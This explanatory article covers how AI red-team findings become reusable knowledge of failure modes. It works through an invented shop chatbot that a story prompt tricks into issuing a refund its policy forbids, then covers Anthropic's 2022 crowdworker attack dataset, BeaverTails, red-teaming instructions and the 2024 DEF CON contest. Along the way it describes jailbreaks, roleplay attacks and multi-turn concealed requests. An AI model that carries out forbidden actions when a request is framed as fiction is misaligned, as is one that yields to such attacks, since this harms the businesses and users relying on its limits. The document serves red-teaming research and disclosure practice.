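# Turning red-team findings about AI systems into reusable knowledge of failure modes

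## From one tester's transcript to a known type of failure

In artificial intelligence, red teaming means probing a system to make it fail, usually to find failures before they do damage. The testers may be a company's own staff, outside experts, volunteers or other AI systems. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy, and follows it through Cold War simulations to the testing of computer networks. Red teaming became common in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

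A successful red-teamer ends up with a finding, which is a transcript of the inputs to the system and the outputs it should not have produced. On its own, a finding has little value to anyone else because it shows only that one system failed once, in response to one wording. Developers and other testers get more use out of a failure mode, a recurring way in which a system fails, with the finding as one example. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming is merely "a performative exercise" unless the organisation tracks the problems its red team identifies, fixes them in order of risk and checks the fixes.

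Since 2022, companies, researchers and volunteers have tried several ways to identify failure modes from findings, including attack datasets, public contests, vulnerability databases, incident archives and standard reporting forms. The work involves six steps, but few projects complete all of them.

### One refund, six steps

In an invented example, an online shop runs a chatbot that can issue refunds, and the shop's policy allows them within 30 days of purchase. A tester asks for a refund on a kettle bought four months ago, and the chatbot declines. The tester then asks for help with a short story in which a kind shop assistant refunds the kettle. The chatbot writes the story and also issues a real refund.

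To make a finding useful to others, someone has to record, reproduce and classify it, merge it with any duplicates, generalise it, and use the result in tests or training.

A good record holds the whole conversation, the date, the refund policy in force, the tools the chatbot could use and the exact version of the model behind it. A screenshot of the chatbot's last message, "Your refund is on its way!", would be nearly useless to the shop's engineers. Testers often leave out the version because they do not know it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on reporting systems for AI, gives the example of Anthropic's Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes and is available through a website, a programming interface and other companies' products. Most of the reporting systems surveyed in the paper collect only the model's name, or leave the rest to free text.

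Reproducing the finding means sending the same messages again, preferably by someone other than the original tester. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so a single retry is weak evidence. Suppose the story produces a refund in 7 of 20 fresh conversations and the plain request in none. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unwanted behaviour, is then 35%. At that rate, three independent retries will all fail to produce a refund about 27% of the time, and an engineer who stops there will close the report as unfounded. The system may also have changed since the original test. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, point out that most consumer models run on the company's own servers, where users cannot easily see which version they are getting. Outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the company has fixed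 it.

Classification needs a taxonomy, a fixed set of categories for labelling findings. The refund fits several categories. By technique it is an attack through fiction, by component it is a payment tool with no check on it, and by harm it is a financial loss. Another tester would search by technique and an engineer by component, so neither would find the case if the shop filed it only under "fraud". Some of the systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed sort by flaw and others by tactic or harm, so information collected for one does not translate easily into another.

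The shop then has to handle near-duplicates. A second tester gets a refund with the same story in Spanish, and a third gets a discount code by asking for a poem. Whether these count as one problem or three depends on the rule for merging. If the shop merges too freely, it overlooks a separate weakness filed under an old ticket, while merging too little makes a hundred rewordings of one trick look like a hundred problems.

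To generalise, the tester tries the attack with another product, a larger sum, a different genre or a different model. Suppose the chatbot carries out almost any action that a story describes. That is a failure mode, and testers can use it to predict failures nobody has seen yet, such as the chatbot changing a delivery address. "Refunds kettles in stories" would be too narrow a description to predict other failures, and "is easy to trick" would be too broad to help anyone fix the problem.

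Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, automated much of this for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps. Their program reads an agent's logs, proposes named failure modes with evidence for each, and removes duplicates. Four language models then label fresh logs independently, and the program accepts the list only if their agreement, corrected for chance, reaches a kappa of at least 0.75. Such agreement shows that the list can be applied consistently, but not that it is correct, so the researchers also compared its labels with those of human experts. Lists built for six different domains had little in common, with two lists sharing on average 14% of the entries found in either. This is modest evidence against a universal catalogue, since in one test a coding agent solved 68% of its tasks with a fixed catalogue of fourteen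 failure modes and 70% with the tailored list.

The last step turns the failure mode into a test for every new version, a set of training examples, or a warning to other shops. A test that repeats the exact kettle story loses its value once the model has learned that story. Training can also make the chatbot turn away customers who give long but true accounts of a broken kettle. A small batch of retries can mislead when checking the fix, just as it can when reproducing the fault. If the fix has only cut the attack's success rate from 35% to 10%, all 20 retries in a batch will still fail about one time in eight.

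### Flaws, vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents

People who report AI failures use several words that sound interchangeable but have different meanings. The definitions below of flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident follow Longpre and colleagues, who drew them from earlier work in security and safety engineering.

| Term | Meaning | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | One observed failure, with the inputs and outputs that show it | The transcript of the kettle story |
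| Failure mode | A recurring way in which a system fails | The chatbot carries out real actions that a story describes |
| Flaw | Conditions or behaviour that let a system violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects | The chatbot can issue refunds that the 30-day rule forbids |
| Vulnerability | Conditions that could lead to an incident, as security professionals use the word, usually with an attacker in mind | A swindler could use stories to take money |
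| Hazard | Conditions that could lead to an incident, as safety engineers use the word, with or without an attacker | An honest customer could set off a refund by telling a story |
| Incident | A real event in which harm, loss or a policy violation has occurred | The shop has paid out money it did not owe |

The categories overlap. If the tester works on a practice copy of the shop with no real money, the transcript is a finding and evidence of a flaw, which a security team will call a vulnerability and a safety engineer will call a hazard. If the tester uses the live shop and the refund reaches a bank account, the same conversation is also an incident.

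"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms, and it matters most for failures with no attacker. A chatbot that gives slower, worse answers to customers with foreign names has a flaw, but a security team could reasonably say there was no break-in. Cattell and colleagues had earlier defined a flaw differently, as unexpected behaviour outside the model's defined intent and scope. Under their definition, the chatbot's behaviour can count as a flaw only if someone has already written down what the chatbot is for.

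### What AI borrowed from software security

Software security has had a shared system for this kind of knowledge since 1999, when Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) began. This public catalogue gives each known vulnerability a number. Each vulnerability has one record, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same issue. Software makers, research groups, national response teams and others assign the numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports that 48,171 were assigned in 2025 and that the engineer Jerry Gamblin forecast about 70,000 for 2026.

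The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) sets out how to deduplicate vulnerabilities. Two vulnerabilities should get separate numbers if engineers can fix them independently, and a single number if the assigner is unsure. Products that share the same faulty code share a number. Assigners can later merge or split numbers, and must explain why they have withdrawn one. Every record names at least one product that is, or may be, affected, and gives the type or cause of the vulnerability where the assigner can determine it. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), speakers at a July 2026 forum stressed that a record identifies a vulnerability but does not indicate whether to fix it first.

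The usual reference for types is a second list, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. MITRE's *New to CWE* gives the example of CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials", in which a developer has written a password into a product's source code, where administrators cannot change it. The entry describes the mistake, its usual consequences and possible remedies, and lists CVE records of real products that had the problem. A reader can therefore go from a single case to its type, and then to other cases of that type. People who collect AI failures want the same link between findings and failure modes.

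The third element is coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which governs who learns of a problem and when. *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, describes how information passes from the finder to the maker and other stakeholders, and eventually to the public, usually with a fix or advice. The parties often agree on an embargo, keeping the problem secret while the maker works on the fix. The purpose, according to CERT/CC, is to reduce the advantage of attackers, who may benefit from a public warning that comes with no remedy. Finders and makers still disagree about how long the embargo should last.

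If the kettle refund had come from a coding error, such as a date field that accepted future purchase dates, all this would have worked well. The error would have received one number and one weakness type, the shop would have corrected a few lines of code, and the finder could have published the finding.

### Three reasons the fit is poor

AI outputs vary from run to run. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software*, a 2024 paper, contrasts them with the predictable outputs of traditional software and concludes that this makes consistent assessment difficult. Cattell and colleagues see a more basic problem, which is that a model has no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state and is expected to make some mistakes. In their example of a spam filter, one missed email is not worth reporting, and even thousands may call for no more than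 routine retraining, but an easy method for getting any email past the filter is worth a report. Other failures are unacceptable even once, and finding them can take many conversations. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in one conversation out of a hundred, a tester needs about 300.

Many flaws also have no complete patch. There may be no faulty line of code to correct, and the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose. Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, likewise judge many AI vulnerabilities only partially patchable. This undermines the embargo, which normally ends when the fix is ready. The chip maker NVIDIA concludes that CVE numbers, which exist for discrete and fixable weaknesses, should be assigned to the software around a model and almost never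 to the model itself. That is sensible advice for the shop, whose engineers can protect its money, whatever the chatbot writes, by requiring a separate approval for any refund after 30 days. The advice helps less when the text itself is harmful, because there is no payment tool to restrict.

The CVE rules do not exclude AI, and they forbid assigners to decide based on the type of technology alone. But they advise against treating a bypass of an inherently imperfect detection method as a vulnerability. This advice seems to cover many jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent.

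The remaining difficulty is that whether a behavior counts as a failure can depend on the system's intended use. A database that leaks passwords has failed, whatever its owner wanted it for. But playing along with a story about a generous shop assistant is a failure for a chatbot that controls a shop's refunds and correct behavior for a writing aid. An outsider often cannot tell which standard applies. Cattell and colleagues use Facebook's content moderation as an example. A damning report may show only an understandable mistake, and the company can dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is working within its parameters. They propose that developers document each model's intent and scope in advance, and that an independent panel settle disputes.

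### What a transcript leaves out

Even a perfect record of the kettle conversation would omit much of what the tester knows. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the classic account of such knowledge. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," he wrote in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), or, in the better-known wording of *The Tacit Dimension*, "we can know more than we can tell". His examples were riding a bicycle and swimming, which people can do without being able to explain how they keep their balance or stay afloat. Polanyi's explanation is that people can describe what they are attending to, but are unsure or ignorant of the things they rely on in order to attend to it.

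People now often use the term "tacit knowledge" both for what a skilled person cannot put into words and for what they could but haven't. In red teaming, a better reporting form can help only with the second kind.

Of the information that gets lost, records of failed attempts are the easiest to keep. Before using the story, the tester may have tried flattery, urgency and a false claim to be the manager, all of which the chatbot resisted. Testers tend to submit only the conversation that worked, so the next tester repeats the failed attempts, and nobody can work out how often attacks on this chatbot succeed.

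The hunch behind the attack is harder to write down. Perhaps the chatbot had gone along with a joke for slightly too long that morning, and the tester felt that it would go further with a fictional story than with an argument. The essay *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* notes that Polanyi counted informed guesses and hunches as part of exploration, though people cannot always state them as propositions. A colleague who reads the transcript can repeat the kettle story, but would need something closer to the hunch to think of the next attack.

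Testers also form a sense of how severe a failure is. After several hours with the chatbot, a tester may suspect that telling it a story makes it ignore every rule the shop has set, and that the refund is the least serious result. A form with a box for financial loss will record the price of a kettle but not this suspicion. Only further testing could show whether the suspicion is right, and someone has to know about it to run the test. Such knowledge can also be lost when people leave, and Majumdar and colleagues warn that when an organisation retires an AI system, it may lose what its staff had learned about recognising that system's failures.

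## Anthropic's 2022 collection of crowdworker attacks

The simplest way to avoid losing failed attacks is to keep every conversation. Between November 2021 and June 2022, the AI company Anthropic paid several hundred people to attack its chatbots and kept almost everything they typed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting 38,961 attacks, which Anthropic released in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Other researchers have since built training data and safety tests from the collection, but they discarded much of what Anthropic kept.

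### The testers and the record

The 324 testers were US-based crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online. Anthropic found 307 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork. About 50 people carried out about 80% of the attacks, and some testers were far better at attacking than others. Only 115 answered a survey about their age, education and background. Because the answers were anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether different kinds of people found different failures.

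The instructions told testers to "make the AI behave badly" by getting it to say offensive and harmful things. They suggested a few topics, such as stereotypes about other cultures or help with a robbery, and encouraged testers to think of their own. The researchers deliberately let each tester decide what counted as "harmful". Before starting, the tester wrote a short description of the planned attack, which records a little of the tester's thinking that a transcript omits.

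At every turn, the tester saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. This gave the tester two chances to catch a failure, and gave Anthropic a large set of comparisons for training a preference model, a second AI system that scores how harmless a reply is. Most conversations lasted between one and four turns. At the end of each conversation, the tester rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

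For each attack, Anthropic stored the transcript, the tester's plan and rating, an anonymous tester ID, the type and size of the model, and the preference model's score for the most harmful reply. Because the records include failed attacks, anyone can calculate a success rate or compare testers' methods.

Anthropic removed conversations that seemed to contain personal details such as addresses or phone numbers, although the chatbot had made some of these up. It left duplicates in. Testers on Mechanical Turk earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, and some reused the same sentence repeatedly, changing only a word or two.

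### Deciding which attacks succeeded

Testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. To check these ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 conversations on the same scale. The kappa for the tester and the three reviewers was only 0.32, where 1 means perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it to 0.49, and leaving out the tester's rating raised it to 0.55. All three figures are well below the 0.75 that Cemri and colleagues require. Given this disagreement, the 35% is better read as the testers' opinion of their own work than as a measurement of the chatbots.

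The raters may have been unable to judge some replies. Testers asked for help with making bombs and drugs, and the researchers did not know whether those testers knew enough to tell a working recipe from nonsense.

The reviewers also labelled the 1,000 conversations, choosing up to two of 20 topics for each. The most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying and cheating. Reviewers also often chose "Other", so Ganguli and colleagues think a fixed list is unlikely to cover everything. The researchers used software to place similar conversations close together on a map of the whole collection, and named the clusters by hand. They found some clusters they had not expected, including a small one of subtle attempts to obtain misinformation.

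The labels describe the subject of an attack but not the technique, so anyone looking for attacks that used flattery or fiction has to read the transcripts or the testers' plans.

### Results for twelve chatbots

Anthropic assigned testers at random to one of twelve chatbots (four types, each in three sizes) without telling them which. The table gives the sizes in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

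| Type of chatbot | How it worked | Attacks at 2.7 / 13 / 52 billion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Language model shown one sample conversation | 1,151 / 2,587 / 1,414 | No harder to attack at larger sizes |
| Prompted | Shown 14 samples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation | 2,044 / 2,174 / 17,739 | About as easy to attack as the plain type |
| Rejection sampling | Wrote 16 replies and showed the two that the preference model scored as least harmful | 1,445 / 1,263 / 1,273 | Hardest to attack overall, but often because its answers were evasive |
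| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trained to earn high scores from the preference model | 2,498 / 2,292 / 3,081 | Harder to attack at larger sizes, according to the preference model |

The finding that reinforcement learning works better in larger models depends on the measure. The preference model's scores improved with size, but the testers' ratings showed no clear trend. Anthropic had trained these chatbots to earn high scores from that same preference model, so the training partly explains their good scores, as Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge. The preference model had also learned from the testers' choices, so its scores were not an independent measure of the testers' work.

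The attacks are spread unevenly across the chatbots, which matters to anyone reusing the data. Anthropic aimed 46% of them at the largest prompted chatbot because it needed the testers' choices there to train the preference model. Only 20% went to chatbots trained by reinforcement learning, a type companies had already begun offering to the public.

### Attacks that the data lack

Anthropic's staff had also attacked the chatbots informally, and they found types of attack that worked but do not appear in the released transcripts. Ganguli and colleagues name one, the roleplay attack, in which the tester got a chatbot trained by reinforcement learning to play a malevolent character. They give it one paragraph and promise to document further failures later.

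The data also contain no attempts to obtain malicious computer code, although the models were trained partly on code. The researchers suggest that more expert testers might have tried this, or that the instructions could have mentioned it. They kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity and say they do not know what the right balance is. More detailed instructions might not have closed every gap. One suggested topic was having the chatbot discuss something as an extremist would, which is close to a roleplay attack, yet the researchers still list roleplay among the attack types missing from the data.

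### From conversations to single questions

Anthropic published the collection partly because few others could afford to make one. The crowdworkers alone cost at least $60,000. Ganguli and colleagues recognised that someone could use the data to train a more harmful model, and they regretted having no neutral forum in which to discuss whether to publish it.

Anthropic first used the data in its own preference model and the chatbots that depended on it. Outside the company, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) used the collection to make *BeaverTails*, a dataset of questions and answers for training safer models. They started with more than 28,000 prompts from Anthropic's data and one other source, and kept only the question that opened each conversation. The prompts average about 14 words. The model Alpaca-7B wrote new answers, and more than 70 crowdworkers checked the pairs of questions and answers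 against 14 categories of harm and labelled each one safe or unsafe. The larger of the dataset's two versions has 333,963 labels for 99,734 different pairs, from 16,851 questions.

These choices suited Ji and colleagues, who needed many consistently labeled examples to train a content filter and make Alpaca-7B safer. But they left out the later turns, the original replies, and the testers' plans and ratings. If a tester had opened with an innocent question and turned to something harmful three messages later, only the innocent question could have been kept.

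Later researchers often used BeaverTails instead of the original conversations. *Representation Noising* (2024), a paper on protecting models from harmful retraining, uses 18,106 examples from BeaverTails both to build its defence and to attack it. *AutoRed* (2025), which presents a program that writes attacks, uses 700 questions from the BeaverTails project for comparison.

*CourtGuard* (2026), a system that judges text against whichever safety policy its user supplies, uses part of BeaverTails as test data. Some of the original labels changed from safe to unsafe or the reverse when checked against a policy, mostly because BeaverTails judges the question and answer together and sorts harms into different categories. Many labels were uncertain to begin with, since the crowdworkers agreed only about 82% of the time on whether a question and answer were safe.

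Accounts of where the BeaverTails questions came from differ. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares four well-known red-team datasets and traces BeaverTails to OpenAI jailbreak prompts and community red teaming, whereas Ji and colleagues, who created BeaverTails, name Anthropic's collection as a basis. Anthropic hosts its collection but does not correct or extend it, and has not set up a list of the papers and systems that use it, so readers have no central place to check.

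### What people who build and reuse datasets report

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had created red-team datasets and 10 who had reused existing ones. All 22 had a background in computer science, 15 were PhD students, and only 3 worked in industry. The interviews are therefore better evidence about university research than about practice inside AI companies.

Some interviewees had reused a dataset because little else was available at the time. Others chose one that earlier papers had used so that they could compare results fairly. They also adopted the definition of harm used by the dataset's creators, and few challenged it. One interviewee did remove 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a 2024 benchmark of about 2,400 test cases, because he disagreed with the labels.

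Another interviewee found that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another. This may be partly because Anthropic left duplicates in its data and nobody had to merge them before passing them on.

Interviewees also found it hard to judge harm without knowing who would use a system and where. One could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he did his research. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that most projects assessed risk for a generic user and ignored the purpose of the product. Few assessed, for example, whether a reply would be more dangerous to a teenager than to an adult. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

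Nineteen of the interviewees studied only single messages. One of the three who studied longer conversations explained that a model may refuse a direct request but comply after several turns that hide the intention. Short, direct questions like those in BeaverTails are therefore a poor test of whether a model can withstand a patient attacker. Anthropic had recorded whole conversations, but other researchers dropped the later turns when they converted the transcripts into questions, because questions are easier to label and to run on many models.

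### An experiment with the instructions

Ganguli and colleagues published their instructions to testers in full, and Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used them in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. The later team first reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human attackers and 190 automated. They found that instructions differ along thirteen dimensions, including length, topic, examples and definitions of harm. The instructions range from a single line to more than 500 words. Those for people often list forbidden actions, while those for AI attackers commonly say to ignore ethical limits.

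The team then ran an experiment with AI attackers. They took the instructions from five real exercises, including Anthropic's, and had a language model rewrite each one at three levels of detail for each of three kinds of harm: physical harm, psychological harm and loss of autonomy. For physical harm, the target was physical harm in general at the broadest level, loss of life at the middle level, and instructions for making a particular poison at the narrowest.

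This produced 45 sets of instructions. The same language model wrote 100 attacks for each set, and a standard program refined them over several rounds against five target models, for a total of 22,500 attacks. Another model judged whether the replies were harmful. After excluding technical failures, Feffer and colleagues had 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
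|---|---|
| Target named broadly / in between / narrowly | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

The dip in the middle of the first row is misleading because it averages over different patterns. For physical harm and loss of autonomy, success fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. The narrowest instructions did best only for psychological harm. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a dangerous and well-guarded target provokes refusals, while a vaguer request gets past the safeguards. They also suggest that short instructions leave the attacker free to use its existing knowledge and long ones supply useful material, whereas medium ones restrict the attacker without helping it much. The main patterns held when the team used a leading commercial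 model as the attacker and when they used one as the target.

The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker than the evidence on specificity. The researchers deliberately varied the kind of harm and the level of detail, but the examples and definitions came with the five original sets of instructions. Only two of the five had examples, which were suggested topics rather than sample attacks, and only two had definitions. The gap between 21.7% and 14.4% therefore comes from comparing two sets of instructions with three others, which also differed in tone, rules and subject.

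It is also unclear how much of this applies to people. The researchers had to switch off the attacking model's reasoning because it refused the task otherwise, and its first attempts failed until the program refined them. A definition of harm might make a model more likely to refuse but help a human tester understand the job. A single model also cannot reproduce the range of skill among Anthropic's 324 testers or get clarification from the organisers. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations are no substitute for research with human participants.

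### Reading results without the instructions

Feffer and colleagues conclude that an attack success rate is "uninterpretable" if the report omits the testers' instructions. That is too strong for a single finding, because a chatbot that has written a working recipe for a poison can do so whatever the tester's instructions were.

It also seems too strong for a success rate, judging by the team's own figures. They estimate that a typical change of target model multiplies the odds of a successful attack by about 1.31, and a typical change in the kind of harm by about 1.24. After allowing for examples and definitions, the remaining differences between the five original sets of instructions multiply the odds by about 1.16. Separately, these changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 21%, 20% and 19% respectively. A reader who does not know the instructions should therefore allow for an error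 of several percentage points, but the success rate is still informative. Part of the difference between instructions also has little to do with wording, since a test for poison recipes and a test for encouraging self-harm measure different things.

Comparisons between models are less reliable. When the instructions named loss of autonomy in general terms, 23.8% of attacks succeeded against version 0.1 of the small model Mistral-7B and 18.3% against version 0.3. With the narrowest instructions, which asked for a long passage from a copyrighted novel, the figures were 9.7% and 17.6%. The first gap is close to the margin of error, but the second is not. If one team had used only the general instructions and another only the narrowest ones, they could have disagreed about which version was safer.

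The claim is most persuasive when a report lists no failures of a particular kind. Anthropic's collection contains no attacks involving malicious code. Its published instructions never suggested code to the testers, and the transcripts show that none of them tried it. A reader with only the transcripts might suppose that the chatbots had resisted such attacks.

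## The 2024 DEF CON contest: showing that one bad answer is part of a pattern

Participants in an August 2024 contest at DEF CON, an annual hacking conference in Las Vegas, mainly had to show that a failure would happen again, which Anthropic's crowdworkers did not have to do. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) reports that 495 participants filed 200 reports over two days and won $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool, but DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* puts the winnings at $7,850, shared among 48 people.

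AI Village, the group behind DEF CON's AI events, ran the contest, called Generative Red Team 2. The targets were OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), and WildGuard, Ai2's filter for harmful requests and answers. A 2023 contest had rewarded single examples of bad behaviour. This time AI Village wanted evidence of a pattern, because a developer can dismiss any single example as a fluke.

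### A model card to attack

The contest was a trial of coordinated flaw disclosure, a scheme that Cattell and colleagues had proposed earlier that year. Under the scheme, a developer describes the model's intended purpose and scope in a document called a model card. A tester submits one or more inputs with the model's outputs and argues that the outputs contradict the card.

The developer checks that the samples support the complaint, then decides whether the behaviour is within the model's scope and violates its intent. It can reject a report because the samples are biased, or ask for more data. A tester who disagrees can appeal to the independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the tester cannot see. After accepting a report, the developer keeps the samples and reruns them on later versions to check whether the flaw has returned. Cattell and colleagues also propose a "common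 use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people have adopted it, even if the card doesn't list it.

All this requires a model card with claims that someone can disprove, but most cards offered little more than benchmark scores. *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* (McGregor, Anoke and Judd, 2024) explains why counting bad outputs would not work instead. A leading model that correctly refuses 99% of requests for toxic text will still produce toxic text billions of times. If each successful prompt counted as a vulnerability, a company might have to report billions, even if they all had the same cause.

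Ai2 and its partner, the UL Research Institutes, therefore wrote a new card for OLMo, claiming that OLMo supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard prevented harmful ones. The organisers made the claims too ambitious so that participants would have plenty to disprove.

### How the panel judged reports

Participants could type prompts into a website built by the security startup Dreadnode, or run them in bulk with Inspect, testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. They submitted reports through Bugcrowd, a platform that companies use to pay people who find security problems. The reports went to a panel with members from Ai2 and UL, and AI Village's *Rubric* gave the panel three criteria.

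| Criterion | Question | Best grade |
|---|---|---|
| Significance | Does the report show a violation of the model card? | Violation, which ranks above "concern" and "low" |
| Consistency | Does a published evaluation already cover the behaviour? | Unknown, meaning that the behaviour is largely untested |
| Evidence | Did the tester build the dataset soundly, and do the statistics support the claim? | Adequate and sound |

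The consistency criterion favoured new discoveries. The rubric used HarmBench as an example. That benchmark's cybercrime tests cover only hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs, which left many other crimes to investigate. A tester could also dispute a published result, but the panel would then examine the data more closely.

The software recorded every prompt and output, including those that testers left out of their reports, so the panel could check whether a tester had hidden the attempts that OLMo resisted. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match the data. But testers could not label each output as safe or unsafe, so they had to describe their judgements in free text. McGregor and colleagues think such labels would have improved the process more than any other change.

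They compare judging a report to a small peer review. To save time, the panel ran quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed. It sent most reports back at the first stage because the flaws seemed insignificant. Most often, the tester had given one example of a known failure mode without showing a systematic flaw.

### What one failure can show

If a tester makes one attempt and it succeeds, the observed failure rate is 100%, but the true rate could be much lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the results. One common version is the Wilson interval. For *k* failures in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, its two ends are:

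(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

One failure in one attempt gives an interval of about 21% to 100% for the failure rate. Twelve failures in 40 attempts give a lower and much narrower interval, about 18% to 45%, which is more informative. If the model card lists a failure rate of 10%, twelve failures in 40 attempts are good evidence against that figure.

One failure in one attempt is not good evidence that a model's failure rate is above 10%, even though its Wilson interval also excludes 10%. A model with a 10% failure rate has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a single random attempt, so one such failure is hardly surprising. The Wilson formula is unreliable for a sample this small. The more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives an interval of 2.5% to 100% for the single failure, and about 17% to 47% for the twelve failures in 40 attempts.

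These calculations assume that the tester chose the attempts before knowing the results. Submitting only the prompts that worked biases the estimated failure rate upwards. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests, and a tester tries 100 and submits only the five that made it fail. Five failures in five attempts give a Wilson interval of about 57% to 100%, which excludes the true rate. The panel could catch this mistake by checking the contest's log for the other 95 attempts.

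If the failures were pure chance, rerunning the five prompts would also reveal that, because each would produce a failure again only 5% of the time. But a prompt may reliably cause a failure because of some quirk in its wording. Rerunning it would confirm that it does, but wouldn't show whether similar prompts do too. To find that out, the tester has to write new variants, decide in advance which ones to count, and report the refusals along with the failures.

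Using more prompt variants also makes the test more reliable. If the true failure rate is 10%, a test with 20 prompts will produce five or more failures only about 4% of the time, so five failures are reasonable evidence of a higher rate. But if an attack raises the rate to 30%, the same test will produce fewer than five failures nearly one time in four, and the tester may wrongly abandon a real discovery. With 100 prompts, the equivalent threshold is 16 failures, and an attack with a 30% failure rate will almost always produce at least that many.

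AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* encouraged testers to break down results by population, because a good average can hide poor treatment of a particular group. But checking more groups makes false alarms more likely. A tester who checks 20 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, has about a 64% chance of at least one. A suspicious result therefore needs a second test on new prompts about the same group.

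### Fifty dollars for a failure, five hundred for a pattern

Many participants came from computer security, where one working demonstration is often enough to establish a flaw. McGregor and colleagues describe a "security engineer" who began by submitting individual jailbreaks and was frustrated when the panel rejected them. On the first day, the panel introduced two levels of payment, $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure.

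The smaller payment kept people interested but also encouraged them to mass-produce jailbreaks for $50 each. At the end of that day, the panel stopped paying for single jailbreaks. Anyone who found one would have to show a more general failure and aim for $500.

The security engineer was probably Dustin Farley, whose *Generative Red Team 2 Review* tells a very similar story and reports the same winnings, $2,350. Farley was new to language models and used them mainly for creative projects. He had to run a prompt at least 20 times before he could submit a report on the website. The panel told him in writing to quote the claim he was disputing and show how far his results differed from it, so he went to the panel's table and asked what a model card was. By the end of the first day, he had submitted six reports and earned four $50 payments.

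The panel then began asking for at least 20 different prompts. That night, Farley wrote 20 prompts that used the same kind of attack, ran each one 25 times, and submitted the results. The 500 outputs were weaker evidence than outputs from 500 different prompts would have been. If OLMo nearly always answered some of the prompts and nearly always refused the others, most of the reruns added little, and the effective sample size was closer to 20.

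The panel asked for more data. Farley learned to run prompts in bulk with help from the AI Safety Institute's staff, and added examples of what worked well, what worked less well and what failed. This earned him his first $500. He won another $500 for a pattern in requests related to cybercrime, and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work.

His first $500 report also changed the model card. According to Farley, the new text warned that small alterations to a prompt could reduce the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to between 66% and 72%. That would roughly triple the failure rate. This warning is far more useful to other people than a single jailbreak, because it describes a type of attack and estimates its effect on requests that Farley never tried. The estimate's accuracy depends on the comparison behind it, and a tester should run the same requests with and without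 the alterations to isolate their effect.

### Legal advice from a general-purpose model

Another participant, whom McGregor and colleagues call the "policy researcher", found a flaw that required no jailbreak. The details match the account in *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* by Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Shea-Blymyer also started with a jailbreak and won a payment after adding some statistics. But he did not understand how a flaw differed from a vulnerability until an organiser explained the difference and pointed him to the paper by Cattell and colleagues. He concluded that he should be attacking the model card.

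Shea-Blymyer knew that language models often make things up, so he looked for a use where this would cause harm. He remembered a lawyer who had used ChatGPT for legal research; the AI Incident Database, a public archive, lists two cases of invented court citations as incidents 541 and 623. When he asked OLMo about nonexistent laws, it described them as if they were real.

Shea-Blymyer submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The panel told him that the report was promising but needed 20 prompts, so he wrote 12 more about other imaginary laws. The report won the prize for the best single submission because it showed that OLMo was unsuitable for a whole class of uses. A precise failure rate mattered less than in Farley's case because Shea-Blymyer had no published figure to disprove. The card claimed that OLMo was suitable for all common uses and didn't mention legal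 advice.

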